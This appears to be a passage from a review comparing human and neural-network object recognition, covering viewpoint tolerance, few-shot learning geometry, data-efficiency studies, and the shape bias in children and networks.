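*Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* describes two experiments that met all three conditions under which Biederman and Gerhardstein had predicted that viewpoint wouldn't matter. People still became slower and less accurate as the difference in viewpoint grew. In *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, Tjan and Legge (1998) gave one reason why the two sides failed to address each other's arguments. Researchers took a small effect of viewpoint as support for one theory and a large effect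 as support for the other, but had no measure of how much viewpoint ought to matter for a given set of objects. Even an ideal observer will find some new views ambiguous if every object in the set is a bent wire, but hardly any if the objects are a cone on a brick and a cylinder on a brick.

In these experiments, how well people tolerate rotation depends on how the shapes differ. They do well when the visible parts differ in kind and badly when the parts differ only in measurements, and performance usually drops somewhat as the angle grows.

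### Networks that learn from many views

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOCHI, a larger test with over 2,000 sets of three pictures of everyday and abstract objects. In each set, two pictures show the same object from different viewpoints, the third shows another object, and the task is to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, people scored 78%. The best network, which had learned from separate images, scored 44%, even with a classifier trained on similar sets of pictures. But when people see such pictures for less than a tenth of a second, they do about as well as these networks.

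In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks trained on several pictures of the same scene, taken from different places. The networks learn to predict where each camera stood and how far away each point in the picture is. They also estimate how reliable their depth predictions are. This confidence is higher for two views of the same object, which fit together, than for views of different objects. To find the odd one out of three pictures in MOCHI, the researchers fed the pictures to the network in pairs and chose the one with the lowest confidence in its pairs. They did not train the network on this task.

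Bonnen and colleagues compared VGGT, a transformer with no built-in rules of geometry, with answers from 350 participants. VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence, people's accuracy rose from 63% in the lowest-confidence group to 92.5% in the highest. People also took longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers. This correlation was 0.80 for grouped trials, but only 0.16 after the researchers controlled for confidence. They acknowledge that it could simply mean the same trials are hard for both people and the network.

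Training on many views doesn't guarantee this result, since VGGT was the only one of four such networks to reach human accuracy. Its first stage is DINOv2, a network trained on separate images, which scored 28.5% by itself. But comparing VGGT with DINOv2 doesn't isolate the effect of its further training, because VGGT could also look for matching points in two pictures together, while DINOv2 processed each picture alone. VGGT also learned from measured depths and camera positions, which are more exact than the information a child gets from two eyes and a sense of its own movement.

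The result still weakens the case that tolerance to viewpoint requires built-in knowledge of objects. VGGT had no description of objects as volumes and relations, yet it did as well as people on abstract shapes and on chairs and cars. But MOCHI, like Han and colleagues' letters, tests whether a learner can match pictures, and it shows all the pictures at once, so VGGT didn't have to remember a new object or learn a name for it.

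After one view, people can recognise a new shape at a very different size, and at another position if they can see it well enough there. They tolerate rotation in depth much less well when objects differ only in their measurements. Networks can acquire tolerance to changes in position, size and rotation in the picture plane from a few dozen other objects, and one network has matched human accuracy across viewpoints after training on scenes. However, a network that learns a new shape by changing its weights can still lose the tolerance that would have let it recognise that shape elsewhere.

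## Learning new three-dimensional objects, example by example

A network keeps the tolerance it acquired in pretraining if the pretrained weights stay fixed and only a linear readout is trained, meaning a simple classifier that separates categories by a flat boundary in the fixed representation. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long suspected that adults learn new objects in much the same way. Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this idea in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* by tracking people's accuracy from one picture of a new object to the next.

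### A different picture on every trial

Lee and DiCarlo used a computer-art program to generate 128 objects and divided them into 64 pairs. Each picture showed one object in shades of grey, at a random angle, size and position, in front of an unrelated natural scene. The picture stayed on the screen for about 200 milliseconds. The participant then pressed F or J to say which object of the pair it showed, and found out whether the answer was right. Nobody told participants which key went with which object, so their first answer was always a guess.

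Each session had 100 trials, and no picture appeared twice, so every answer after the first tested whether the participant could recognise an object in a new view. Seventy people took part, with fifty working on each pair. The researchers averaged those fifty people's answers to get a learning curve for the pair.

On the second trial, after one picture, people were right 65% of the time. They reached 75% after about four pictures, 90% of their final accuracy after about six, and 87% correct on the last trial. These counts include both objects, so four pictures means about two of each. Accuracy also varied widely between pairs, and for the hardest tenth, people averaged only about 65% over the whole session. How quickly people learn a new object therefore depends heavily on the object and on what they have to tell it apart from.

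### Models with one adjustable layer

The fixed part of each model was one layer of a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. Lee and DiCarlo took 344 layers from 19 networks, ranging from early layers to the final output. The adjustable part had a set of weights for each key. If x is the list of numbers that the fixed layer produces for a picture, the score for key c is w_c · x, and the model presses the key with the higher score. After the feedback, a learning rule changes the weights:

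w_c ← w_c + β_c · x

The number β_c is usually positive if pressing that key was right and negative if it was wrong. The researchers tried seven rules that calculate β_c in different ways. Combining each rule with each of the 344 layers gave 2,408 models.

If all the weights start at zero and the model correctly presses F for the first picture, x₁, the weights for F become βx₁ and those for J stay at zero. For the second picture, the score for F is then β(x₁ · x₂) and the score for J is zero. The model will press F again if the two lists of numbers point in broadly similar directions, and J if they point in opposite ones. After one example, its answer depends only on how the pretrained network represents the two pictures. The rule determines the size of β, but this doesn't affect the choice.

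Lee and DiCarlo scored each model by how far its 64 learning curves were from people's. The choice of layer accounted for 99.8% of the variation in these scores, and the choice of rule for less than 0.1%. Layers closer to a network's output generally gave more human-like curves.

The 99.8% figure depends on which layers and rules the researchers compared. The layers ranged from ones that respond to little more than edges to ones that nearly identify the object, while all seven rules added or subtracted multiples of the pictures seen so far. A rule that used knowledge of how objects usually vary, as Bayesian Program Learning does for characters, might have made a real difference. The result shows only that simple reward-driven rules are interchangeable here, not that learning rules don't matter in general.

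The best 1% of the models came fairly close to people. Their predictions were off by about eight percentage points on a typical trial, and even a perfect model would have been off by about five, because each point on a human curve comes from only fifty answers. These models also tended to have trouble with the same pairs as people. Still, the researchers could statistically distinguish every one of the 2,408 models from people.

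### The first five trials

The models differed most clearly from people over the first five trials, when every model was significantly less accurate. Over trials 95 to 100, many models matched people or did better. In an earlier version of the work with 1,932 models, *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, Lee and DiCarlo had already reported that the models fell short mainly when they had few examples.

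The best model averaged 88% over all trials and pairs, compared with 82% for people. But five of the 22 participants who completed all 64 pairs did significantly better than this model, averaging 92%.

Parts of the procedure probably lowered people's performance. Participants worked at home on their own computers, where attention can wander, and each picture appeared too briefly for them to look around it. Without these limits, the early gap might have been larger.

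Practice, on the other hand, may explain some of people's early advantage. Before the experiment, every participant had completed four warm-up pairs, and half of them went on to complete at least 61 of the 64 test pairs. By then they would have known that the background never matters and that an object can appear at any angle. The models started each pair afresh, except that the researchers used pictures from the warm-up pairs to centre and scale the models' representations. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people and animals get better at learning new tasks of a familiar kind, and Lee and DiCarlo acknowledge that they did not measure this effect. A model could also gain experience with the task through meta-learning.

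Lee and DiCarlo also tested only CNNs pretrained on ImageNet, so the early gap they found may not apply to vision transformers or networks trained on billions of pictures. They published their data and scoring method so that other researchers can test such networks on the same trials.

### One picture of each object

A second experiment, with 32 new pairs of objects and 170 people, tested learning from a single picture more closely. In the first ten trials, participants saw the same picture of each object five times. They then had eight test trials with altered versions of those pictures, mixed with two trials that repeated the originals. The experiment used nine kinds of alteration at four strengths each, which made 36 tests.

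People were almost perfect when the object moved, rotated in the picture plane, changed in contrast or appeared in front of a new scene. They did worse when the researchers blurred the picture heavily, changed the object's size a lot or turned it in depth. The models that had come closest to people in the first experiment all did worse than people when the object changed size or when the picture was blurred, noisy or missing some of the object's pixels. For each of the other five kinds of change, at least one of these models did no worse than people. The difficulty with size agrees with what Han and colleagues found with Korean letters.

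The researchers made a correction that favoured people somewhat. They assumed that anyone who was paying attention and remembered the keys would always be right about the original pictures, so they treated errors on the two repeats as a sign of guessing. If people were right on 95% of the repeats, the correction would assume that they guessed on 10% of all trials, and it would raise an observed accuracy of 85% to

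(0.85 − 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 0.89

The researchers did not apply this correction to the models, because they assumed the models had no lapses. Participants and models continued to get feedback during the test, so only the first altered picture strictly tested learning from one example.

### Why a representation sets the speed of learning

The models' results depended almost entirely on their representations, but that doesn't explain what makes a representation good for learning quickly. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) worked out a mathematical answer in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. Their learner picks the category whose average is nearer to the new example, as a prototypical network does, but its representation comes from ResNet-50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs rather than to learn from few examples.

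The researchers tested this learner on pairs drawn from 1,000 categories, such as coatis and numbats, that were not in the network's training set. It was right 92.0% of the time after one picture of each category and 98.6% after five. Guessing would give 50%. With five pictures of each category, an untrained network reached 56%, and a comparison of raw pixels reached 66%.

The theory treats all possible pictures of a category as a cloud of points in the representation. For a new picture from category a, with b as the alternative and m examples of each, the chance of an error is approximately H(SNR), where H(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio:

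SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D·m) + V_b/m + V_a]

R_a² is the average squared distance between a's pictures and the centre of their cloud, and R_b² is the same for b. The signal S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a². If S is 0.6, the distance between the centres is about three quarters of the typical distance from a's pictures to their own centre.

The next term is a bias that arises when one category varies more than the other. Suppose the learner has one example each of categories a and b. The average squared distance from a new picture of a to the example of a is 2R_a², because both pictures lie some way from the centre of a. The average squared distance to the example of b is R_a² + R_b² plus the squared distance between the centres. If a varies a lot and b very little, the example of b can easily be nearer. For one pair of flowers, the learner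 recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. The bias fades as m grows.

D is the number of dimensions along which a's pictures vary. If R_i is the spread along direction i, then

D = (Σ_i R_i²)² / Σ_i R_i⁴

If a cloud spreads equally in twenty directions and not at all in any other, D is exactly 20. If almost all the spread is along one direction, D is close to 1, however many numbers the representation contains.

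More dimensions lower the noise because the learner works with distances between pictures. In a cloud with few dimensions, a new picture may lie close to the example of its own category or far from it. With many dimensions, these variations average out, and most pictures of a category are about equally far apart. The learner can then detect even a small difference between the distances to the two examples.

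V_a and V_b measure how much the pictures of each category vary along the line joining the two centres. Variation in that direction makes pictures of one category look like pictures of the other. More examples reduce the effect of V_b because they fix the position of the boundary more exactly, but V_a is not divided by m, because new pictures of a vary in that direction however many examples the learner has.

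Suppose two categories have equal spread, so the bias is zero, and that S = 0.6, V_a = V_b = 0.01 and D = 20. With one example of each category, the noise under the square root is 1/20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.07, so the SNR is 0.3/√0.07 ≈ 1.13.

| Examples of each category | Dimensions D | SNR | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.64 | 74% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.13 | 87% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.02 | 98% |
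| Unlimited | 20 | 3.00 | 99.9% |

A learner with D = 5 would need four examples of each category to make the dimension term, 1/(D·m), as small as a learner with D = 20 makes it with one. So two learners can use the same rule on the same pictures and still need different numbers of examples. The figures for one example are rough because the full expression has further noise terms. In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a review of the derivation, Kishida notes that some of these terms become negligible only from about three examples on.

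The formula predicted ResNet-50's errors well for many pairs of categories. It also worked for recordings from 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a brain area that responds to whole objects. When Sorscher and colleagues applied the averaging rule to these recordings, it was right 84% of the time after five examples. On the same pictures, it was right 80% of the time with AlexNet's representation and 93% with ResNet-50's.

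The theory also fits two of Lee and DiCarlo's results. In trained networks, the error after a few examples fell from layer to layer, first because the number of dimensions grew and later because the centres moved apart. With no more than about eight examples, the averaging rule did about as well as a more elaborate rule that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. So few examples give the learner too little information for the more elaborate rule to help much.

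### How new the new categories were

The network's training set contained no coatis or numbats, but it included many other small furry mammals. Sorscher and colleagues found that accuracy on new categories rose with the number of categories in the earlier training. They also replaced the example pictures with the categories' names, using a language model's representation of each name to estimate how the network would represent pictures of that category. Without any pictures of the new categories, the learner was right 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than with one picture of each. To place an unfamiliar animal from its name alone, a learner must already represent similar animals in great detail.

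Rule and Riesenhuber (2021), in *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples in Computational Models*, used this kind of overlap to explain learning from few examples. They trained a CNN on 2.4 million photographs from 2,000 categories and then trained simple classifiers on 100 others. A classifier that took the network's scores for the 2,000 known categories as input could learn a new category from as few as two examples, along with two pictures of other things. Classifiers that used earlier layers needed many more. One of the new categories was car wheels, and the network had already learned bicycle wheels, steering wheels and Ferris wheels. Its scores could represent a car wheel by its resemblance to these, much as a person might describe a platypus as something like a duck and a beaver.

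ImageNet has no similarly close matches for Lee and DiCarlo's invented objects, so they are a stricter test of learning a new shape. People have no category for these objects either, but they have seen many solid things turn, move and get farther away, and that experience could help with any object. The models did worse than people when the objects changed size or the pictures were degraded, which suggests that training on ImageNet gives them less of this general knowledge than people gain from a lifetime of seeing.

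### More dimensions or fewer

In his doctoral thesis, *Rapid Visual Object Learning in Humans is Explainable by Low-Dimensional Image Representations* (2022), Lee attributed the early gap to dimensions that networks have and people lack. He showed that learning slows when pictures vary in directions irrelevant to the task. This seems to contradict Sorscher and colleagues' conclusion that extra dimensions reduce errors.

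The formula allows both results, because "more dimensions" can mean two different things. Leave out the bias and the V terms and take one example of each category, so that

SNR = ½ · S · √D

Sorscher and colleagues' claim holds S constant. If the total spread of the pictures stays the same and is divided among more directions, each direction contributes less, and SNR grows with √D. But suppose instead that every additional direction brings its own variation, of size v. The total spread is then R² = D·v. If d is the distance between the centres, S = d²/(D·v), and

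SNR = d² / (2v√D)

This falls as D grows. With d² = 12, v = 1 and 20 dimensions, S is 0.6 and the expected accuracy is 91%. Adding 60 directions with the same variation lowers S to 0.15 and accuracy to 75%. Dividing the original spread among 80 directions instead would raise accuracy to 99.6%.

So the two accounts don't conflict. The difference between them depends on whether a network's extra dimensions divide up existing variation or add irrelevant variation of their own, and one has to measure which they do. The difference doesn't come from the learning rules, because averaging the examples of each category and adding multiples of them to a set of weights are nearly equivalent after a few trials.

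Lee tested the role of irrelevant variation by removing it. He used people's judgements of how similar objects look to create representations with fewer dimensions, a method he calls perceptual alignment. An abstract for his 2022 talk, published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, describes the original gap as "minor, but statistically significant" and reports that the aligned models learned from a few examples as efficiently as people. The thesis also describes a riskier prediction, that if people lack certain dimensions, they should be unable to learn tasks that depend on them, even though the original networks can. Lee found that the aligned models correctly predicted such failures. This is better evidence than the faster learning alone, because many changes might speed up a model's learning, but few would also predict what people can't learn.

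However, the models were aligned using people's similarity judgements, which contain information about which differences people ignore. People may have learned to ignore those differences over many years. The result suggests that a simple readout is enough to explain fast human learning if it starts from the right representation. It doesn't explain how people acquire that representation, and Geman and colleagues' elastic matching left the same question open for digits.

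Measurements of brains are broadly consistent with Lee's account. Sorscher and colleagues estimated that pictures of a category vary along about 12 dimensions in macaque inferotemporal cortex and about 35 in ResNet-50. But the monkeys had seen grey computer-generated objects, while the estimate for the network came from photographs, so the pictures may explain part of the difference. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the same theory to brain scans of people. Some areas of visual cortex supported more accurate few-shot classification than others, mainly because the centres of the categories were further apart there. Across the layers of most networks, accuracy depended more on the number of dimensions. Brains and networks may therefore reach similar accuracy in different ways.

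Fast learning also doesn't seem to require human-like representations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship. Models whose representations were most or least like people's did well with few examples, and those in between did worst. Researchers at BIFOLD, an institute in Berlin, found that adjusting representations to fit human similarity judgements improved few-shot learning. A simple linear adjustment worked only for large models trained on billions of images. For smaller models, the researchers had to train a separate model to imitate human judgements and then use it to train the smaller ones.

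### The same 36 pictures, six times over

In their 2024 study of learning dynamics, Huber and colleagues concluded that networks match people's data efficiency, which seems to contradict Lee and DiCarlo. Huber and colleagues tried to give people and networks the same learning conditions. They made their objects with a simulation of embryos and evolution, which produced three parent objects from a 20-sided solid and then 100 descendants from each parent. The descendants of one parent formed a category, so its members had a family resemblance but no single defining feature. The categories were called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. People in a pilot test struggled to learn them, so the researchers kept only the most similar half of each.

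Twelve people from the University of Bern's participant pool learned the categories from 36 pictures, two views of each of six objects per category. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the participant chose a category and found out whether it was right. After each pass through the 36 pictures, known as an epoch, participants took a test without feedback on 51 new pictures. Some showed the training objects from new angles, and others showed new members of the categories. There were six epochs, each with its own test pictures.

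Six networks pretrained on ImageNet received the same pictures for the same number of epochs. Three were older CNNs (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), two were newer CNNs (ConvNeXt and EfficientNet), and one was a vision transformer. The researchers fine-tuned each network twenty times, without adding altered copies of the pictures.

| Learner | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
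|---|---|---|
| People | 78.96% | 75.35% |
| Older CNNs | 92.27% | 74.64% |
| Newer networks | 96.34% | 83.13% |

Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. After learning from only 36 different pictures, the older CNNs did about as well as people on new pictures, and the newer networks did better. This is good evidence against the claim that a pretrained network needs thousands of examples of a new category.

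It is less clear that the two sides were equal, because the researchers selected results on both. The human averages include only the 7 of 12 participants who counted as learners, meaning that their accuracy started significantly below their own training average and finished significantly above it. Excluding people who never learned raised the human average. If the 5 excluded participants had all been guessing on the last test, the average for all 12 would have been about 58%.

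The same rule could have excluded someone who learned very fast. One participant did significantly better than chance within the first trials, and Huber and colleagues attributed this to prior knowledge. But nobody could have seen these objects before, so luck or quick learning seems just as likely. A person who grasped the categories after five pictures would also have had little room to improve on their own average.

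The researchers took each network's accuracy from its best epoch, but people's accuracy from their last. They did this because some networks fitted the training pictures too closely and got worse towards the end. Engineers often stop training early for the same reason, but they normally use a separate set of pictures to choose when to stop. Choosing by the test results inflates the scores, because an epoch can come out best partly by luck. One of these choices favours people and the other favours networks, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel exactly.

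Huber and colleagues measured data efficiency as the gain in test accuracy per training picture in each epoch. For epoch i, with A_i as the test accuracy, this is

(A_i − A_{i−1}) / 36

People, older CNNs and newer networks had similar average gains in accuracy per picture. However, averaging the gains over the epochs cancels all the intermediate accuracies and leaves only the first and last. For people, the average is (75.35 − 33.33)/(6 × 36) ≈ 0.19 percentage points per picture. Two learners with the same final accuracy will therefore have the same average, even if one of them learned almost everything from the first five pictures.

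### What generalisation lag measures

People and networks did differ in how their accuracy on training pictures compared with their accuracy on new ones. Generalisation lag is the average gap between the two while learning is under way:

ΔG = (1/|E|) · Σ_{i in E} (accuracy on training pictures − accuracy on new pictures)

The set E leaves out epochs before training accuracy was clearly above chance and epochs after a network's test accuracy began to fall. People's lag was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Among the networks, ConvNeXt had the smallest lag (0.048), followed by VGG-16 (0.107), AlexNet (0.122), the vision transformer (0.178), ResNet-50 (0.232) and EfficientNet (0.256). Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its lag.

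Huber and colleagues concluded that networks first learn features specific to the training pictures and only later turn them into general representations, while people form general representations from the start. The lag is real, but it doesn't have to mean that networks generalise late, because they, like people, were clearly above chance on new pictures by the second epoch. The networks seem to have learned the categories and memorised individual pictures at the same time, with the memorising going faster.

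People's tiny lag could partly reflect poor memory. They saw each picture six times for less than a third of a second, and still got a fifth of the training pictures wrong. A learner that can't memorise 36 pictures has to rely on what the members of a category have in common, so it will do about equally well on old and new pictures. The newer networks had a considerable lag but were still more accurate than people on new pictures. A learner with a large lag has therefore memorised its examples, but it may still have learned the category.

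The timing of the measurements also made the lag smaller, because learners gave their training answers during an epoch, while they were still improving, and took the test at the end of it. In the last epoch, people were 3.6 percentage points better on training pictures than on new ones. Their average lag over epochs two to six was only 0.2 points, so they must have done slightly better on new pictures in some of the earlier epochs. The networks were tested on the same schedule, so timing can't explain why their lag was so much larger.

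### Why the headlines differ

Lee and DiCarlo found that people learn faster than every model they tested, but Huber and colleagues found that networks are as data-efficient as people. Most of the disagreement comes from what each team asked its learners to do and when it measured them.

| | Lee and DiCarlo | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell two objects apart | Sort objects into three categories |
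| Training pictures | 100, none repeated | 36, each shown six times |
| What changes in the network | A linear readout | The pretrained weights |
| Earliest reported test on new pictures | Second trial | After 36 training trials |
| People's practice beforehand | At least four other pairs | Ten trials with sea animals |

Repeated pictures probably help networks more than people. A network that can change millions of weights gains something from every pass through the same pictures, even if part of the gain is memorisation. When no picture appears twice, remembering a particular picture doesn't directly help, and there is no generalisation lag because the learner always answers about a new picture.

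Fine-tuning may also have helped the networks. With a fixed representation, a readout can only use distinctions that the pretrained layer already makes, whereas fine-tuning can strengthen the ones that separate Lauz from Puns. But fine-tuning also requires estimating far more weights from the same few pictures. Neither team compared the two methods on its own objects, so it is unclear from these experiments how much of the difference is due to fine-tuning.

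The comparison depends most on when learning is measured. People's advantage in Lee and DiCarlo's experiment was clearest in the first five trials, and many models had caught up by the end. If Lee and DiCarlo had reported only the last few trials, they too could have concluded that networks match people. Huber and colleagues first tested their learners on new pictures after 36 training trials, when an early advantage could already have disappeared. Both results are compatible with people learning more from the first few pictures and pretrained networks catching up within a few dozen.

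Huber and colleagues' data allow a partial check of this, because all 36 training pictures were new to the participants in the first epoch. But seven people gave only 84 answers between them in their first twelve trials, so the standard error is about five percentage points. Lee and DiCarlo had 3,200 human answers for each trial number, enough to detect a small advantage after one or two pictures.

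## Extending a new name by shape, colour or texture

The adults who learned Lauz, Puns and Eulf got feedback on every training picture. Young children usually get much less help. They hear a word once or twice while doing something else, and have to work out both what the speaker means and what else the word applies to. A child who assumes that things with the same name have the same shape can name many new objects correctly after one example. Psychologists call this assumption the shape bias. People tend to classify or name an object by its shape even when its colour, texture or size matches a different category.

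### One encounter with "chromium"

In the best-known experiment on fast word learning, described in *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978), nursery-school teachers used the word "chromium" for olive green. A teacher setting up for snacks might point to two trays and ask a child to bring the chromium one, not the red one. The child could do this without paying attention to the new word. Nineteen three-year-olds heard the word once this way, and the researchers tested them seven to ten days later.

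Eight of the 19 children picked olive when asked to find the chromium one among nine colours. Six of 20 children who had never heard the word also picked olive, probably because it looked like the odd one out, and the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. Some children had learned only part of the meaning. Of the eight who understood questions about which words name colours, four said that "chromium" did and that "tearval", a nonsense word, didn't. The children heard the word twice more ten weeks later, and by the end only one had learned it completely. Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half the children had picked up something from the first encounter. They called this fast mapping, and contrasted it with the slow "extended mapping" that follows.

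Later accounts often leave out how slow the learning was. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, cite the experiment as evidence that infants learn a word's meaning from a single exposure and remember it a week later. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, points out that fewer than one in ten of the three-year-olds seemed to have linked "chromium" to olive green. Children did better in later experiments, but these usually had more explicit teaching, little or no delay before the test, only two options to choose from, and words for objects or simple actions.

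Even partial learning from a single encounter seems to happen only if the child already knows that some words name colours. Carey and Bartlett describe a dissertation in which Rice taught "red" to 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. They needed 85 trials on average, and four still couldn't tell red from green by name after 1,000 more. But in the chromium experiment, children who knew only a few colour words learned as much as those who knew nine or more.

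### From one dax to others

Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) tested how children and adults extend an object's name to other objects. According to Scientific American, a researcher called a wooden toy a "dax" and then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher asked whether each toy was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was. According to a grant summary on Grantome, two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all extended the name to objects of the same shape, whatever their size or texture.

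Suppose a learner sees one dax, which is small, blue, wooden and U-shaped. Being a dax could require a match in any combination of size, colour, material and shape, or in none of them. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and the first dax fits all of them. A toy that matches only in shape is a dax under two rules, the one that requires shape alone and the one that requires nothing. Two rules also allow a toy that matches only in colour. A learner that considers all 16 rules equally likely gives each toy a 2/16 = 12.5% chance of being a dax, so it can't choose between them.

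Now suppose the learner starts with a probability of 80% for the rule that requires only shape, and divides the remaining 20% equally among the other 15. The chance that the toy with the matching shape is a dax becomes

0.80 + 0.20/15 ≈ 0.81

and for the toy with the matching colour it is 2 × 0.20/15 ≈ 0.03.

The shape bias depends on the kind of word. In a reply to Landau and her colleagues, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) summarised their evidence that three-year-olds extend a noun for an object by shape, an adjective by colour or texture, and a preposition by spatial relations. In several experiments, children who heard no name and were only asked to find another object that "goes with this" didn't prefer shape. Preschoolers also often extend a new object's name by function instead of shape if they see what the object is for and this explains why it is built the way it is.

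### Teaching toddlers a shape bias

The shape bias becomes more robust between 18 and 24 months, according to Yee, Smith and Jones. Children also begin to learn object names faster as they approach their second birthday. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested whether learning names produces the bias, and whether the bias then speeds up the learning of names. They suggested that a child first learns that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, and then generalises that objects with the same name have similar shapes. An earlier analysis had found that this is mostly true of the first 300 nouns children learn.

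Eight 17-month-olds came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of invented objects. The objects in a pair had the same shape and name, such as "zup", but differed in everything else. Another eight children had no training. In the tests, an experimenter held up an object, named it and asked the child to get another one. The child chose from three new objects, one matching the first in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child who guessed would choose the shape match 33% of the time.

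A second experiment gave 24 other children one of three kinds of training. One group received the original training, another played with the same objects without hearing names, and a third learned names for pairs of objects that matched in colour or texture.

| Training | Same-shape choices for the training objects | Same-shape choices for new objects with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Names for shape categories, first experiment | 88% | 70% |
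| None | 36% | 34% |
| Names for shape categories, second experiment | 66% | 65% |
| Shape categories without names | 62% | 32% |
| Names for colour and texture categories | Chose by colour or texture instead, 67% correct | 34% |

The children who heard no names learned to attend to the shapes of the training objects, but not to those of new ones. Only the children who had learned names for shape categories acquired a general shape bias. In the first experiment, parents reported that these children learned 41 new object names outside the laboratory in eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups didn't differ in how many other words they learned.

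Parents in the first experiment might have started teaching more words at home because they knew about the training. The second experiment makes this less likely, because all the parents brought their children in equally often and only the group taught names for shape categories showed the full effect. However, each group had only eight children, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The experimenter named each object at least ten times a session, so each trained child in the first experiment heard each name at least 140 times (2 objects × 10 namings × 7 sessions). After more than two hours of this training, the children could extend a new name from one object to others. The training resembles meta-learning in neural networks.

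The toddlers learned when to rely on shape, but they may already have been able to perceive it. The infants in Ayzenberg and Lourenco's experiments noticed changes in an object's skeleton before they knew many names. Smith and colleagues left open whether learning names builds on an existing representation of shape or helps to create it. Experiments with newly hatched animals are a better way to find out where shape perception comes from.

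### Shape against colour, and shape against texture

In 2017, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues adapted the children's test for one-shot networks trained on ImageNet. The networks had to match an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour, and they generally chose the shape match. But the strength of this shape bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, even though they classified photographs about equally well. Feinman and Lake (2018) found that simple networks can develop a shape bias after as few as three examples of each of four categories. The toddlers' training was similar, with two objects in each of four categories. In the networks, the bias also predicted when they began to learn new names faster.

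Geirhos and colleagues (2019) seemed to find the opposite, but they compared shape with texture instead of colour. They made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network names the shape S times and the texture T times, its score is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that adults score about 0.96 for shape bias and four-year-olds about 0.90, while networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Networks trained on the repainted pictures relied much more on shape, and the researchers concluded that the texture bias came from the training pictures, not the networks' design.

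Networks with a texture bias can still use shape when it is the only cue. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) tested three CNNs on pictures of 61 everyday objects. The networks named 80 to 90% of the coloured pictures correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15% when the pictures were grey and by a further 30% when only silhouettes remained, but it was still far above chance. People also had more trouble with silhouettes, though they did better than the networks. The cat with elephant skin therefore tests which cue a network relies on more when both are available.

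### Training on what an infant can see

A newborn's vision is blurred and nearly colourless, and misses faint contrasts. Lu and colleagues imitated this in a network's training. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 and degraded the training photographs to match, starting with what a newborn could see and ending with sharp pictures. For colour, they mixed a grey and a coloured version of each picture:

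I_t = (1 − S_t) · I_grey + S_t · I_colour

where S_t rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. They blurred the pictures less and less to imitate growing acuity. For contrast, they separated each picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark and deleted the patterns too faint for a given age.

ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 after normal training on 1.5 million photographs, and 0.90 after the version of the new training that favoured shape most. A more moderate version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the normally trained network (65.0% against 63.0%). Another reached 0.83 but was about four percentage points less accurate. Lu and colleagues chose the settings for these versions on a smaller set of photographs and used them unchanged on the larger one, so the 0.90 isn't just the best of many attempts.

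Contrast affected the shape bias more than blur, which earlier researchers had concentrated on. The bias was 0.73 when only contrast developed, 0.41 when only acuity did, and 0.85 when acuity, contrast and colour developed together. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong contrasts mostly carry an object's overall structure and faint ones mostly carry texture. The bias was weaker when the network received the same degradations in random order.

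The preference for shape appeared at a point in training that corresponded to about 20 months of age, close to when children develop the same preference. This agreement is weak evidence because the researchers chose how many months each pass through the photographs stood for.

The way a network uses labels can also affect its shape bias. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design on two goals, labelling pictures correctly and modelling what pictures look like in general (generative training). The shape bias was closest to people's when training combined the two goals. They also cite evidence that removing fine detail from the input can produce part of the shape bias that others had credited to generative training. This fits the results from infant-like vision.

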